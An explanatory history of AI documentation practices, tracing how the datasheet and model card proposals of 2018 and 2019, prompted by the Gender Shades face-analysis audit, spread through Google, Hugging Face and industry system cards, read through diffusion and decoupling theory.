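# Model cards and system cards: how an academic documentation proposal became industry practice

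## The documents and the ideas needed to follow their spread

A model card is a document that developers release with a trained machine-learning model. It describes the model's purpose, test results and limits. A system card covers a deployed AI system, which includes the model and the filters, policies and product around it. A datasheet covers a dataset, the collection of examples from which a model learns. Researchers proposed datasheets and model cards in 2018 and 2019, and as of 2026 the leading AI companies publish a system card with most of their major models.

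The documents have grown much longer. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in Atlanta in January 2019, proposed "short (one to two page) records" from which a reader could quickly learn a model's proper uses and how its error rates differ between groups of people. A system card may hold hundreds of pages of test results, according to *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (The AI Research Center, 2026). Someone choosing a model could read a 2019 model card in a few minutes, but a 2026 system card takes a working day or more, and most of it concerns safety tests. Model cards can also be long, so a better way to tell the two apart is by what they describe.

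### Dataset, model and system

One of the two worked examples in the 2019 paper is a model that detects smiles. To build such a model, developers start with a dataset of face photographs, each labeled as smiling or not smiling. During training, a program gradually adjusts a large set of numbers used in a calculation until the calculation gives the right label for most of the photographs. The calculation and its final numbers are the model. Given a new photograph, the model returns a score for how likely the person is to be smiling.

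That score becomes useful only when someone builds a product around it, such as a camera that takes the picture once everyone in the frame smiles. The system is the whole camera, including its engineers' decisions about how high the score must be before the shutter opens, what the camera should do in poor light, and whether the photographs leave the device.

A datasheet for the photographs can record where they came from and who labelled them. It cannot show how often the smile detector errs, because two teams can train quite different models on the same photographs. A model card can report the errors, separately for older and younger faces if the developers tested for that. It does not show how the camera will behave, which also depends on the threshold the engineers set. If they set it too high, the shutter will stay shut for people whose smiles the model scores low, even though the model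 is unchanged. A thorough account of the camera would be little help to another company that wants the same model for a different product. Mitchell and colleagues described model cards as complements to datasheets and suggested that developers publish the two together.

Companies that reuse their models made the case for a separate document about the system. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), quotes a 2022 example from Meta. Meta's image classifiers all predict what is in a picture, but one system may use such a classifier to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts. An error that only makes recommendations less interesting in one system could remove a user's photograph in the other. OpenAI told the agency that a system's effects depend on the use case and on the developer's precautions, including use policies,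 access controls and monitoring for abuse. A system may also contain several models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them, so a card for any one of the models would leave out the router.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call judging a whole system or company by one part of it an "abstraction error". They add that AI systems keep changing because of adjustments to the model, new software around it and shifts in what users do, so an auditor's accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. System cards probably go out of date faster than datasheets, because a published dataset can stay the same for years.

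Organizations use the terms "model card" and "system card" inconsistently. NTIA describes a system card as a disclosure about how an entire system performs a task, which may include a step-by-step account of what happens to an input. Anthropic uses the term for documents on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Other developers publish much the same material and call it a model card. Readers therefore have to check what each document covers, whatever its title.

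### Reinvention

Sociologists and communication scholars study how new practices spread in a field called the diffusion of innovations. The field goes back to a 1943 study of farmers who took up hybrid corn, and by 1980 Rice and Rogers had counted more than 3,000 titles in it. In much of the early work, researchers treated an innovation as a fixed thing that people either adopted or did not, and they regarded any change an adopter made as a distortion.

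Rice and Rogers (1980), in *Re-invention in the innovation process*, argued that such changes deserve study in their own right, using an example from public transport. Dial-A-Ride was a bus service that passengers ordered by telephone. Ford Motor Company, which helped to design several of the schemes, described it in *Computer Models for Designing Dial-A-Ride Systems* (1972) as door-to-door travel in a fleet of small shared vehicles. Eight years later, Rice and Rogers described a flexible small-bus route that fed passengers into the regular bus lines. Philip Oxley, in a 1975 trade article, *Big new field for Dial-a-Ride*, counted about 100 systems in the six years since the first one opened in Mansfield, Ohio. Britain's first ran in Abingdon with a single 16-seat van, on Tuesdays and Sundays only. Someone counting adoptions of Dial-A-Ride would count Abingdon and Mansfield once each and learn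 little about the service either town had.

Rice and Rogers sorted reinventions by whether the change was intentional and where it came from, and both distinctions matter for documents too. A company may drop a heading from a template because it has decided not to disclose something or because the heading makes no sense for its product, and the published page looks the same in either case.

Rogers returned to the idea in the textbook *Diffusion of Innovations*, which defines reinvention as the degree to which users change an innovation while they adopt and implement it. The You On AI Field Guide's *Reinvention (Rogers)* describes how Rogers came to see it as a sign of commitment, since adopters who adapt a practice tend to keep it. But the fact that a practice lasts does not show whether it still does what its inventors wanted. For example, a town that turns a door-to-door service into a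 feeder for its bus lines may have adapted the idea sensibly to its streets, or it may have lost the passengers who could not manage the bus.

### Coercion, imitation and professional norms

Even when every adopter is free to change a practice, the versions often converge. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, first published in 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that once a set of organisations forms a recognisable field, the people who run them make them more and more similar while trying to change them. They attributed this to three processes, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative.

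Coercion comes from whoever controls the law or the money. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) quote a charity director in California who recalled that a programme director at the Hewlett Foundation believed in planning and said the charity needed a plan: "So we did it, of course." They collected many similar answers.

People imitate others when they are unsure what works. The students in the bathroom fit best under imitation, because nobody had ordered them to change, and a candidate who cannot tell what an interviewer wants does well to copy the people who already have the job.

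Professional norms spread through trained people. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, give the example of personnel departments. Psychologists developed a theory of staff selection and certified specialists in it, and all kinds of organisations then created departments for those specialists.

These pressures can act together, but the evidence for each is different. Coercion can be traced through a statute, a contract or a condition on a grant. Signs of imitation include borrowed wording and a rival that adopted the practice first. Professional norms can be traced through people who carried a method from one employer to the next. None of these pressures guarantees a uniform result. Boxenbaum and Jonsson warn in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that many researchers have mistaken similarity for the cause of a practice's spread, when it is a possible outcome.

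### Decoupling and its two kinds

Meyer and Rowan asked why organisations keep so many rules and offices that seem to have little to do with their work. They argued that these bring legitimacy. An organisation with the expected departments and procedures looks prudent to investors, courts and the public, whether or not the procedures make it more efficient. A building needs No Smoking signs even if nobody enforces them, because an owner without them risks a charge of negligence. A firm gains from commissioning econometric analyses that, in their words, "no one may read, understand, or believe", because the analyses reassure investors about a plan beforehand and help managers defend themselves if it fails.

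Rules that an organisation adopts for the sake of its standing can get in the way of its work, and managers who enforced them all strictly would mostly produce a public record of inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore decouple their formal structure from their daily work. They keep the structure in place, let the work proceed independently, and avoid inspecting the gap closely. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because checking is costly and unsettling. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. They thought the confidence it sustains might even bring out people's best efforts, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse.

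Their examples mix two situations that later scholars separated. An unenforced No Smoking sign is a rule that nobody follows. A hospital that treats patients according to its rules but avoids collecting cure rates lacks evidence that the treatment makes them well. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the first a gap between policy and practice and the second a gap between means and ends. They argue that the means–ends gap has become the more common and more consequential one, as demands for accountability push organisations to carry out what they have announced. Where nobody can trace results back to activities, they expect monitoring those activities to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them in perpetual reform and draw resources away from their main goals.

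Bromley and colleagues looked for both gaps among charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen organisations, found 93 that had a strategic plan or were writing one, and analysed the 80 interviews that had enough detail. In 24 cases the plan had not changed daily work, and some directors could not find it or called it a doorstop. In 49 cases planning had become routine. One youth group always had a three-year plan in force, and its director compared the work to painting the Golden Gate Bridge. The leaders in this larger group could not tell for certain whether planning helped their mission. The division between the groups is somewhat uncertain, since the researchers agreed on how to code charities' use of their plans only 74% of the time in a final check.

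Idle and working plans had similar motives. An outside demand or pressing need, usually to do with funding, had played a part in 21 of the 24 idle plans and 44 of the 49 working ones. The two groups differed more in participation, as people beyond the director and the board had helped draw up 44 of the working plans and 16 of the idle ones. A plan could sit idle despite good intentions. The head of an infertility support group had meant to carry out the plan but then found there was no money to hire anyone.

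Each gap takes different evidence to establish. To find a gap between policy and practice, one compares what an organisation announced with what it did. In *Explaining institutional decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac did this for large American corporations that announced programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, using six years of data to study why some bought the shares and others did not. Records of activity, however complete, don't help establish a gap between means and ends. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers studying corporate responsibility programmes have to move from asking whether companies carry them out to asking what the programmes do for the environment and society. With the No Smoking sign, anyone could count cigarettes in the corridor for a week. Learning whether the sign protects the staff's health would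 take medical records, a comparison with similar buildings and probably some years, since the staff may be smoking just as much in the yard.

The remedies also differ and can conflict. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, examines the labels that certify fish, timber or coffee as sustainable. The bodies behind these labels write concrete, uniform requirements and back them with strong incentives to stop firms from taking the label and ignoring the rules. But the causes of pollution or poor wages are complex and vary from place to place, so uniform requirements fit some places badly. They also discourage producers from using their own judgement. Tighter enforcement may therefore lead firms to meet the standard's requirements without achieving its goals. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the studies it draws on disagree. Some found that certification improved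 firms' social and environmental record, while others found a modest effect, no effect or a negative one.

There is a gap between policy and practice when a company promises a system card and never publishes it, or describes safeguards in the card that its engineers do not apply. Outsiders can easily detect a missing card, but they need access to the company to detect an unapplied safeguard. A different problem arises when a company runs every test it describes and publishes the full results, but a hospital or a job applicant is still no better able to judge whether the model is fit for the use that concerns them, which a longer card would not fix.

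NTIA found in 2024 that developers often present their cards as following the 2019 paper, although the documents vary widely in breadth and depth. The name and the citation have clearly spread. The history that follows examines which parts of the proposal each adopter kept, changed or dropped, and under what pressure. It also considers whether the documents still help people find out what a model is suited to and whom it works poorly for.

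## 2018 to 2019: the proposals for datasheets and model cards

In the spring of 2017, developers could pay to use face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM or Face++, a computer-vision company based in China. The software labeled the person in a photograph as male or female. None of the three companies published its software's accuracy on the existing public tests for this task or said what data the software was trained on. Microsoft warned that its service "may not always be 100% precise", and the terms of use for Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

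*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured what the companies had left out. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had earlier found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research. The public collections of test photographs were of little use because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. The researchers instead gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and their populations were towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

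| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first row might reasonably have thought any of the three systems good enough for a general audience. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Checking for skin colour alone could also have misled a buyer. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so a test on male faces alone would have shown nothing wrong.

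Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone to test whether poor photographs explained the gap. The African portraits were on the whole less sharp and less uniform than the European ones, but the South African set had consistent lighting and poses and included both skin groups. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and no one else, although only 91 of the 437 portraits showed lighter-skinned people. Darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data, so the researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Outsiders could not check this because the companies had not described the data.

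### Datasheets for datasets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so an engineer tracing a fault in a circuit can look up how each part behaves. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the same for the datasets used in machine learning. They released a first draft in March 2018, a month after the conference at which *Gender Shades* appeared. In it they observed that no hardware builder would buy a component without a datasheet, while people were training models on datasets whose limits they did not know.

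"Datasheets for Datasets" included two worked examples, one of which was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that had become a standard test for face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru cited an estimate that 77.5% of the people in it were male and 83.5% were white. One research team had reported 97.35% accuracy on the collection without breaking the figure down by race or gender. Someone who knew the collection's make-up would have had reason to doubt that the system would be as accurate on a mostly Black population.

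The 2018 draft sorted its questions into seven groups:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, who paid for it, and what other tasks it might suit.
- Composition: what each item is, how many there are, and, where the items concern people, how they divide by age, gender and so on.
- Collection: who gathered the data, what any crowdworkers earned, whether the data are a sample of something larger, and what is missing.
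- Preprocessing: what the creators cleaned or removed, and whether they kept the raw version.
- Distribution: the licence, the fees and any limits on access.
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset, whether there is a list of errors, and how users will learn that it has become obsolete.
- Legal and ethical considerations: whether the people concerned knew of the collection and consented to it, and whether it could expose them to harm or legal action.

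"Datasheets for Datasets" had changed by January 2020, after trials with product teams. Most of the legal and ethical questions had moved into the groups on composition and collection, and uses had a separate group. The questions had also been reworded to discourage answers of just yes or no, and a new one covered the money and energy used in collection.

Gebru and colleagues intended datasheets to give users the facts they need to choose a dataset, and wanted the questions to prompt dataset makers to reflect. They advised makers to read all the questions before collecting any data. A team that reads the question about consent while planning its study can still ask people for it, instead of having to record at release that nobody asked.

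The 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" insists that nobody should automate the process of creating a datasheet. The 2018 draft had suggested reducing the work with an interactive survey that would produce a datasheet automatically from the creator's answers. The two positions are not completely opposed, since a person would still have to think of the answers, but the change shows that the authors had come to value the creator's reflection most. That makes success hard to judge from outside, because a program could correctly fill in the number of images, the licence and the file format, and the datasheet would be useful to readers even if its makers had reflected on nothing.

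The draft also gave reasons why organisations might refuse to write datasheets. Candid answers could expose a company to lawsuits or bad publicity, or reveal valuable information to a competitor. The work would burden small organisations more than large ones, although small organisations might also use datasheets to show that they were more open than their bigger rivals. Near the end, the draft called for a "datasheet for models", with questions about how a trained model behaves.

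### The nine sections of a model card

Gebru, who had also helped write the datasheets proposal, was at Google by October 2018. There she, Margaret Mitchell and seven others proposed the model card. They divided it into nine sections, which developers could adapt.

The first section, model details, covers who built the model and when, its version and type, and where to send questions. A reader can use this to spot a conflict of interest or to work out whether a known fault affects the version at hand. Under intended use, the developers name the tasks and users they had in mind and the uses they consider out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from the warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

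The third section, factors, covers anything that might affect how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the instrument that captured the input (a cheap camera, for example), or the surroundings (dim light, for example). Developers list the factors they expect to matter and the ones they tested, then explain any difference between the two lists. This is demanding because developers have to disclose gaps in their own testing. If the makers of a face detector know that skin type matters but have no test photographs labelled by skin type, they are supposed to say so where customers will read it.

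In the metrics section, developers explain which measures of error they chose and why, give the threshold at which a score becomes a decision, and say how uncertain the figures are. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that a model card on a web page could include a slider, so that readers could move the threshold and see how the errors change. The evaluation data section describes the examples used for testing, which should include hard cases as well as public datasets that let others repeat the work. For a model meant for a workplace where everyone is much alike, the paper recommended one test on people like the staff and another on people from outside, including children and elderly people. The training data section should ideally be as detailed as the evaluation data section.

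The seventh section of a model card, quantitative analyses, gives the results. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for disaggregated evaluation, meaning a separate error rate for each group or condition, first for one factor at a time and then for combinations of factors. It explains the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Because the court considered sex and race separately, it did not consider Black women as a group.

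The eighth section, ethical considerations, covers sensitive data, possible harms, who might suffer them and what the developers did about them. If the developers could not estimate a risk, they should say that they considered it but do not know how large it is. The last section, caveats and recommendations, covers any remaining concerns, such as a group missing from the test data or a further test needed in light of the results.

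Mitchell and colleagues intended these one or two pages for a wide range of readers, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. They did not explain how a rejected job applicant would find out which model the employer had used.

### Four error rates, and what an average hides

A smile detector can correctly report a smile (a true positive, TP), correctly report none (a true negative, TN), report a smile that is not there (a false positive, FP), or miss a smile (a false negative, FN). Mitchell and colleagues recommended publishing four rates calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

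| Rate | Formula | In the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people who are not smiling, the share it marks as smiling |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Of the people who are smiling, the share it misses |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Of the faces it marks as smiling, the share that are not |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Of the faces it marks as not smiling, the share that are |

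The first two rates are calculated from people's actual expressions, and the last two from the detector's predictions. They are easy to mix up, and Mitchell and colleagues did so on their own sample card, where they paired the false discovery rate with predictions of "not smiling" instead of "smiling".

The difference matters when one group smiles more than another. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 are smiling, and that the detector finds 45 of them but also marks 10 of the other 50 as smiling. Its false positive rate is 10/50, or 20%, and its false negative rate is 5/50, or 10%. Its false discovery rate, the share of reported smiles that are mistakes, is 10/55, or about 18%. Now suppose the detector has the same false positive and false negative rates in a second group of 100, where only 10 people are smiling. It finds 9 of the 10 smiles and wrongly marks 18 of the 90 other faces,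 so its false discovery rate rises to 18/27, or about 67%.

Which error rate matters most depends on a person's relationship to the system. In the paper's example of a surveillance camera, the operators want few false negatives, so that nobody goes undetected, while the people being filmed want few false positives. Some definitions of fairness require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Equality of opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and equality of odds requires equal false positive rates as well.

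A single average hides these differences between groups. Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the model makes 45 errors on the majority and 20 on the minority. The average error rate is 6.5%, very close to Microsoft's overall figure in *Gender Shades*, but the rate is 5% for the majority and 20% for the minority. If the developer then reduces the majority's errors to 25, the average falls to 4.5% while the minority's rate stays at 20%, so a team that tracks only the average has little reason to work on the smaller group.

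Disaggregated figures are imprecise when the groups are small. With 20 errors among 100 people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 12% to 28%. If the developer splits them into four equal subgroups, the interval for a subgroup with 5 errors among 25 people runs from about 4% to 36%. This is why Mitchell and colleagues asked for confidence intervals beside the results. A good card also requires collecting more examples of the people who are scarce in the existing test data, not just dividing that data more finely.

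### The smile detector and the toxicity classifier

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two completed cards. The first describes a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built in 2018. They trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs. The card lists its intended uses as fun applications such as adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people, and finding smiling photographs in an album. It lists judging emotion as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the photographs looked only at the shape of the mouth and face.

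Across the whole test set, all four error rates were between 4% and 14%, but the results were less even across age and sex groups. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for the other groups, so many of the older men whom the detector marked as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. The authors concluded that the model might be unsuitable for a diverse audience, and that more training on pictures of older men might help. As the arithmetic above shows, a group can also have a high false discovery rate simply because its members smile less often in the photographs, so a careful reader would compare it with the false positive rate, which the card also gives.

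The card has no results by race or skin type. CelebA has no labels for either, and the researchers knew of no public dataset of smiling faces that did. The card lists skin type as a relevant factor, cites *Gender Shades* as the reason, and notes under caveats that it was not tested. The first published model card therefore did not show whether the classifier's accuracy varied with skin type, the question that had done most to prompt model cards. Readers of the card could at least learn of this gap, whereas buyers of face-analysis software in 2017 could not learn of such gaps in the products they bought.

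The second card covers a commercial product, the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The classifier scores how likely people are to find an online comment rude enough to drive them out of a discussion. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators, not for fully automatic moderation. The test used artificial comments made by inserting words such as "gay" or "Black" into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless. Real comments would have been a poor test because so many of those that mention certain groups are abusive.

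"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives a toxicity classifier's pinned AUC for each identity word. An ordinary AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guessing. The pinned version mixes comments about one group with comments about all the others, so it drops if the classifier scores everything about that group too high or too low. Calculating it doesn't require a score threshold, which suits a product whose customers set their own.

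"Model Cards for Model Reporting" printed results for versions 1 and 5 of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier side by side. Version 1 did badly on several words, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 was much more even. Jigsaw's users had already run into the fault in version 1, and the team had worked to reduce it. Mitchell and colleagues argued that a card at launch might have revealed it sooner, and that developers need a new card for each release. Both points are sensible, though the first assumes that the team would have thought of testing those words before anyone complained. The improvement is also narrower than the graphs suggest, because the artificial comments covered a small set of very specific sentences, a limitation stated on the card. The test came from an earlier paper co-written by Lucy Vasserman, who was also an author of the model card paper.

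### Data statements, nutrition labels and FactSheets

Several other groups were working on similar documents at the same time. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) covered only collections of speech and writing, so they could ask more precise questions than those in a general datasheet. A data statement names the variety of the language, the age, gender and background of the speakers, and the same details for the people who labelled the material. It also describes the situation in which people were speaking or writing. Bender and Friedman cited surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they had studied, apparently always English.

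One of Bender and Friedman's example data statements covers about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Roughly 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian television cooking contest, and most of the sixteen expert labellers were native speakers of Danish. Anyone considering a filter trained on those tweets for a Canadian school, for example, would want to know both facts. Bender and Friedman proposed a long version of the statement to accompany the dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words to appear in every paper that used it. They estimated that writing the long version would take two to three hours once the information was available. They also imagined a scenario in which a professional association makes data statements compulsory in 2028, papers from under-represented regions then decline, and researchers stop making new datasets because it is easier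 to reuse an old one and copy its statement.

In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) proposed a label for datasets modelled on those on food packaging, and built a prototype with seven modules. People have to write some modules, such as the account of where the data came from, while software generates others, including summary statistics and charts of how any two columns vary together. They tried the prototype on a database of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. One module compared the payments with census figures and found a slight tendency for more money to go to areas with more white residents. This would warn someone about to train a model on the data that location might stand in for race. The prototype handled only tables, and Holland and colleagues limited their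 work to small ones. They also pointed out that the census, or any other data used for comparison, could itself be biased.

IBM, whose classifier had the highest average error in *Gender Shades*, produced the proposal closest to a modern system card. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document for the whole service that a customer buys. A speech translation service, for example, may use separate models to transcribe, translate and speak, and the service can be unsafe even if each model is safe. The paper based its proposal on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in telecommunications and transport use to state in writing that a product meets a standard. The supplier does the testing, and the declaration is often voluntary. A FactSheet would cover the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and history. Suppliers could add test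 results later but could not remove any.

Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in nearly the whole FactSheet while engineers built the service. Gebru and colleagues came to want the opposite, and the disagreement is about what the document is for. Automation helps keep figures accurate and up to date for customers, since people forget to update forms, but it defeats the purpose if the aim is to make a team stop and think. Model cards fall in between, because a program can recompute error rates for each new version, but developers must decide which groups matter and which uses to warn against.

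### Limits the authors conceded

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that the section on model details should not force anyone to disclose private information or proprietary training techniques, and that companies might share less than academic groups. Where training data were proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, they asked only for basic details, such as how the examples were distributed across groups. Their own toxicity card labels its training data proprietary, though it mentions that they include comments from online forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. Companies would probably have ignored a stricter template, but these exemptions meant that a developer could follow the proposal faithfully and outsiders might still have to guess at the cause of an error, as they had with Microsoft, IBM and Face++.

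"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. The paper considered it unlikely that cards could soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. A developer could make a model look better without inventing any numbers, by choosing an easy test set or leaving out the group with the worst results. Gebru and colleagues likewise said that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

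Arnold and colleagues also feared that suppliers would pick test conditions that flattered their services, but they were more hopeful about preventing it. They wanted the industry to fix the metrics and conditions in advance. They considered outside testing onerous and thought most services could do without it if the definitions were precise enough for customers to repeat the tests themselves. Third-party certification, they thought, would probably make sense only for the highest-stakes uses, regulated business and the public sector. Mitchell and colleagues had less faith in standard forms. They described model cards as one tool among many and recommended third-party audits, attempts by both experts and laypeople to make models fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

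"Model Cards for Model Reporting" left the question of how readers would use a card to future research. Bender and Friedman said that the benefits of data statements could not be tested until people had adopted them. Holland and colleagues were encouraged by a survey in which more than 80% of American shoppers said they looked at food labels when deciding what to buy. But the law requires every food manufacturer to print the same figures in the same order, so shoppers can compare products. In 2019 no law required a model card, and developers could choose their own tests.

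## 2019 to 2022: adoption by product teams and Hugging Face

While the datasheets proposal was still a draft, Gebru and colleagues gave its questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. They helped some of the teams write datasheets for their own data and noted problems with the questions. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers distributed them among the other sections.

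Outside lawyers prompted a second change. The authors stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts, such as whether the makers had notified the people in the data and whether those people could later withdraw their consent. A reader who knows European data protection law can assess compliance from the answers, and the team does not have to put a legal judgement in writing.

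Both changes probably made teams more willing to answer, but readers looking for ethical problems now have to collect them from several sections and decide for themselves whether they break the law. The model card template kept its separate section on ethical considerations, and a later survey found that most developers wrote nothing about them. One would expect this from the trials with product teams, although the survey did not compare the two layouts.

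By January 2020 several academic groups had published datasets with datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun pilots in their product teams. Gebru and colleagues counted all of this as a gain in transparency, but the pilots were internal, so their effect on transparency is hard to judge. The researchers also concluded that teams with their own systems for tracking data and legal compliance would probably write datasheets only if the work fitted into those systems, even if that meant recording less. Google had already published a shortened datasheet, which it called a data card, with Open Images, a public collection of labelled photographs.

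The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaign groups, tried to turn the competing proposals into common guidance. Its project, ABOUT ML, drew on datasheets, model cards and IBM's FactSheets. Participants at the project's April 2019 workshop also commented on the datasheet questions. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model card paper, also co-wrote a paper on ABOUT ML that year. The Partnership could recommend a form of documentation to its members but could not require one.

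### Google's cards and toolkit

Google began publishing model cards for its own products around this time. By July 2020, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Model Card Toolkit to promote AI model transparency*, it had released cards for open-source models built with MediaPipe, its software for processing video and sound, and for two commercial services that detect faces and objects in pictures. Google's *Model Cards*, an overview for the public, gives the example of a dog breed classifier, whose card might tell users whether it works on dogs that are partly hidden or seen from unusual angles.

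On 29 July 2020 Google released the Model Card Toolkit, free software for writing model cards. In *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*, Fang and Miao (2020) pointed out that different readers need different information about a model. That November another Google engineer, Shukla (2020), gave a more practical reason for the toolkit in *Using Model Card Toolkit for TF Model Transparency*: collecting the information for a useful card can take a long time.

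According to TensorFlow's *Model Card Toolkit*, the toolkit stores a card as a set of named fields. If a team builds its model with TFX, Google's software for running the stages of training in order, the toolkit can fill in some of the fields from TFX's records. Developers enter the rest themselves. The toolkit therefore saved work on the easy fields, but not on those that require the reflection Gebru and colleagues wanted.

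Few people seem to have used the toolkit in public. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) searched public code on GitHub for projects that load the toolkit. After removing false matches and duplicates, they were left with one project that had a model card. The search could not cover private code, where companies may have used the toolkit. Google last changed the toolkit in July 2023 and has since archived it, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

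Google has also narrowed its idea of who reads a card. It now describes cards as technical documents for developers and says regulators and ordinary users may also find them useful. The 2019 paper suggested that people affected by a model's output could use its card to seek a remedy.

### From Google to Hugging Face

Gebru had moved from Microsoft to Google between the two proposals. She left Google in December 2020 during a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, citing breaches of its code of conduct and security policies.

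Gebru, Mitchell (who signed as "Shmitchell"), Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote the disputed paper. Bender also worked on the data statements proposal. By August 2021, McMillan-Major was working at both the University of Washington and Hugging Face. Mitchell also joined Hugging Face.

Hugging Face runs a website where anyone can upload a model for others to download. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that the company started in New York in 2016, working on computational linguistics, and became the most widely used platform of its kind in the early 2020s. By August 2023 the site held more than 300,000 models. Because so many developers depend on it, Hugging Face could act as a gatekeeper, for instance by refusing models without documentation.

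Hugging Face promoted model cards without requiring them. Its *Model Cards* page calls the README in each model's folder the model card. A README is a text file that programmers conventionally use to explain a folder of code, and the site shows each model's README as its front page. The company asks uploaders to describe the model, its training, its intended uses and its limitations, and cites Mitchell's paper for the last two. By December 2020, according to Hugging Face's *About the Model cards category*, all cards had moved into the models' own folders. Anyone who wanted a card for somebody else's model had to post a request on a forum.

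Hugging Face tells new users in its lesson *Building a model card* that they may publish a model without a card or leave out sections. Nobody checks a card's contents or structure. An uploader who writes one line in a README therefore has a "model card", perhaps without having heard of the proposal. As a result, the name spread much faster than if each developer had needed to choose it.

Hugging Face tried to improve the documentation people wrote. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major and Osei, 2021) describes how teams developed templates for Hugging Face's datasets and for GEM, a set of tests for programs that generate language. The teams started from existing templates, identified the groups who would use the documents, and revised their drafts after feedback. In 2022 Mitchell, Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick wrote Hugging Face's *Model Card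 Guidebook*, which came with a new template and a tool for filling it in without programming. Ozoani and colleagues also listed card-writing tools from Salesforce, the US Census Bureau and others, and cards for several large language models, including OpenAI's card for GPT-2.

Completing a full model card takes more than one kind of knowledge. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* assigns the work to a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist who can analyse a model's effects on society. One person may fill all three roles.

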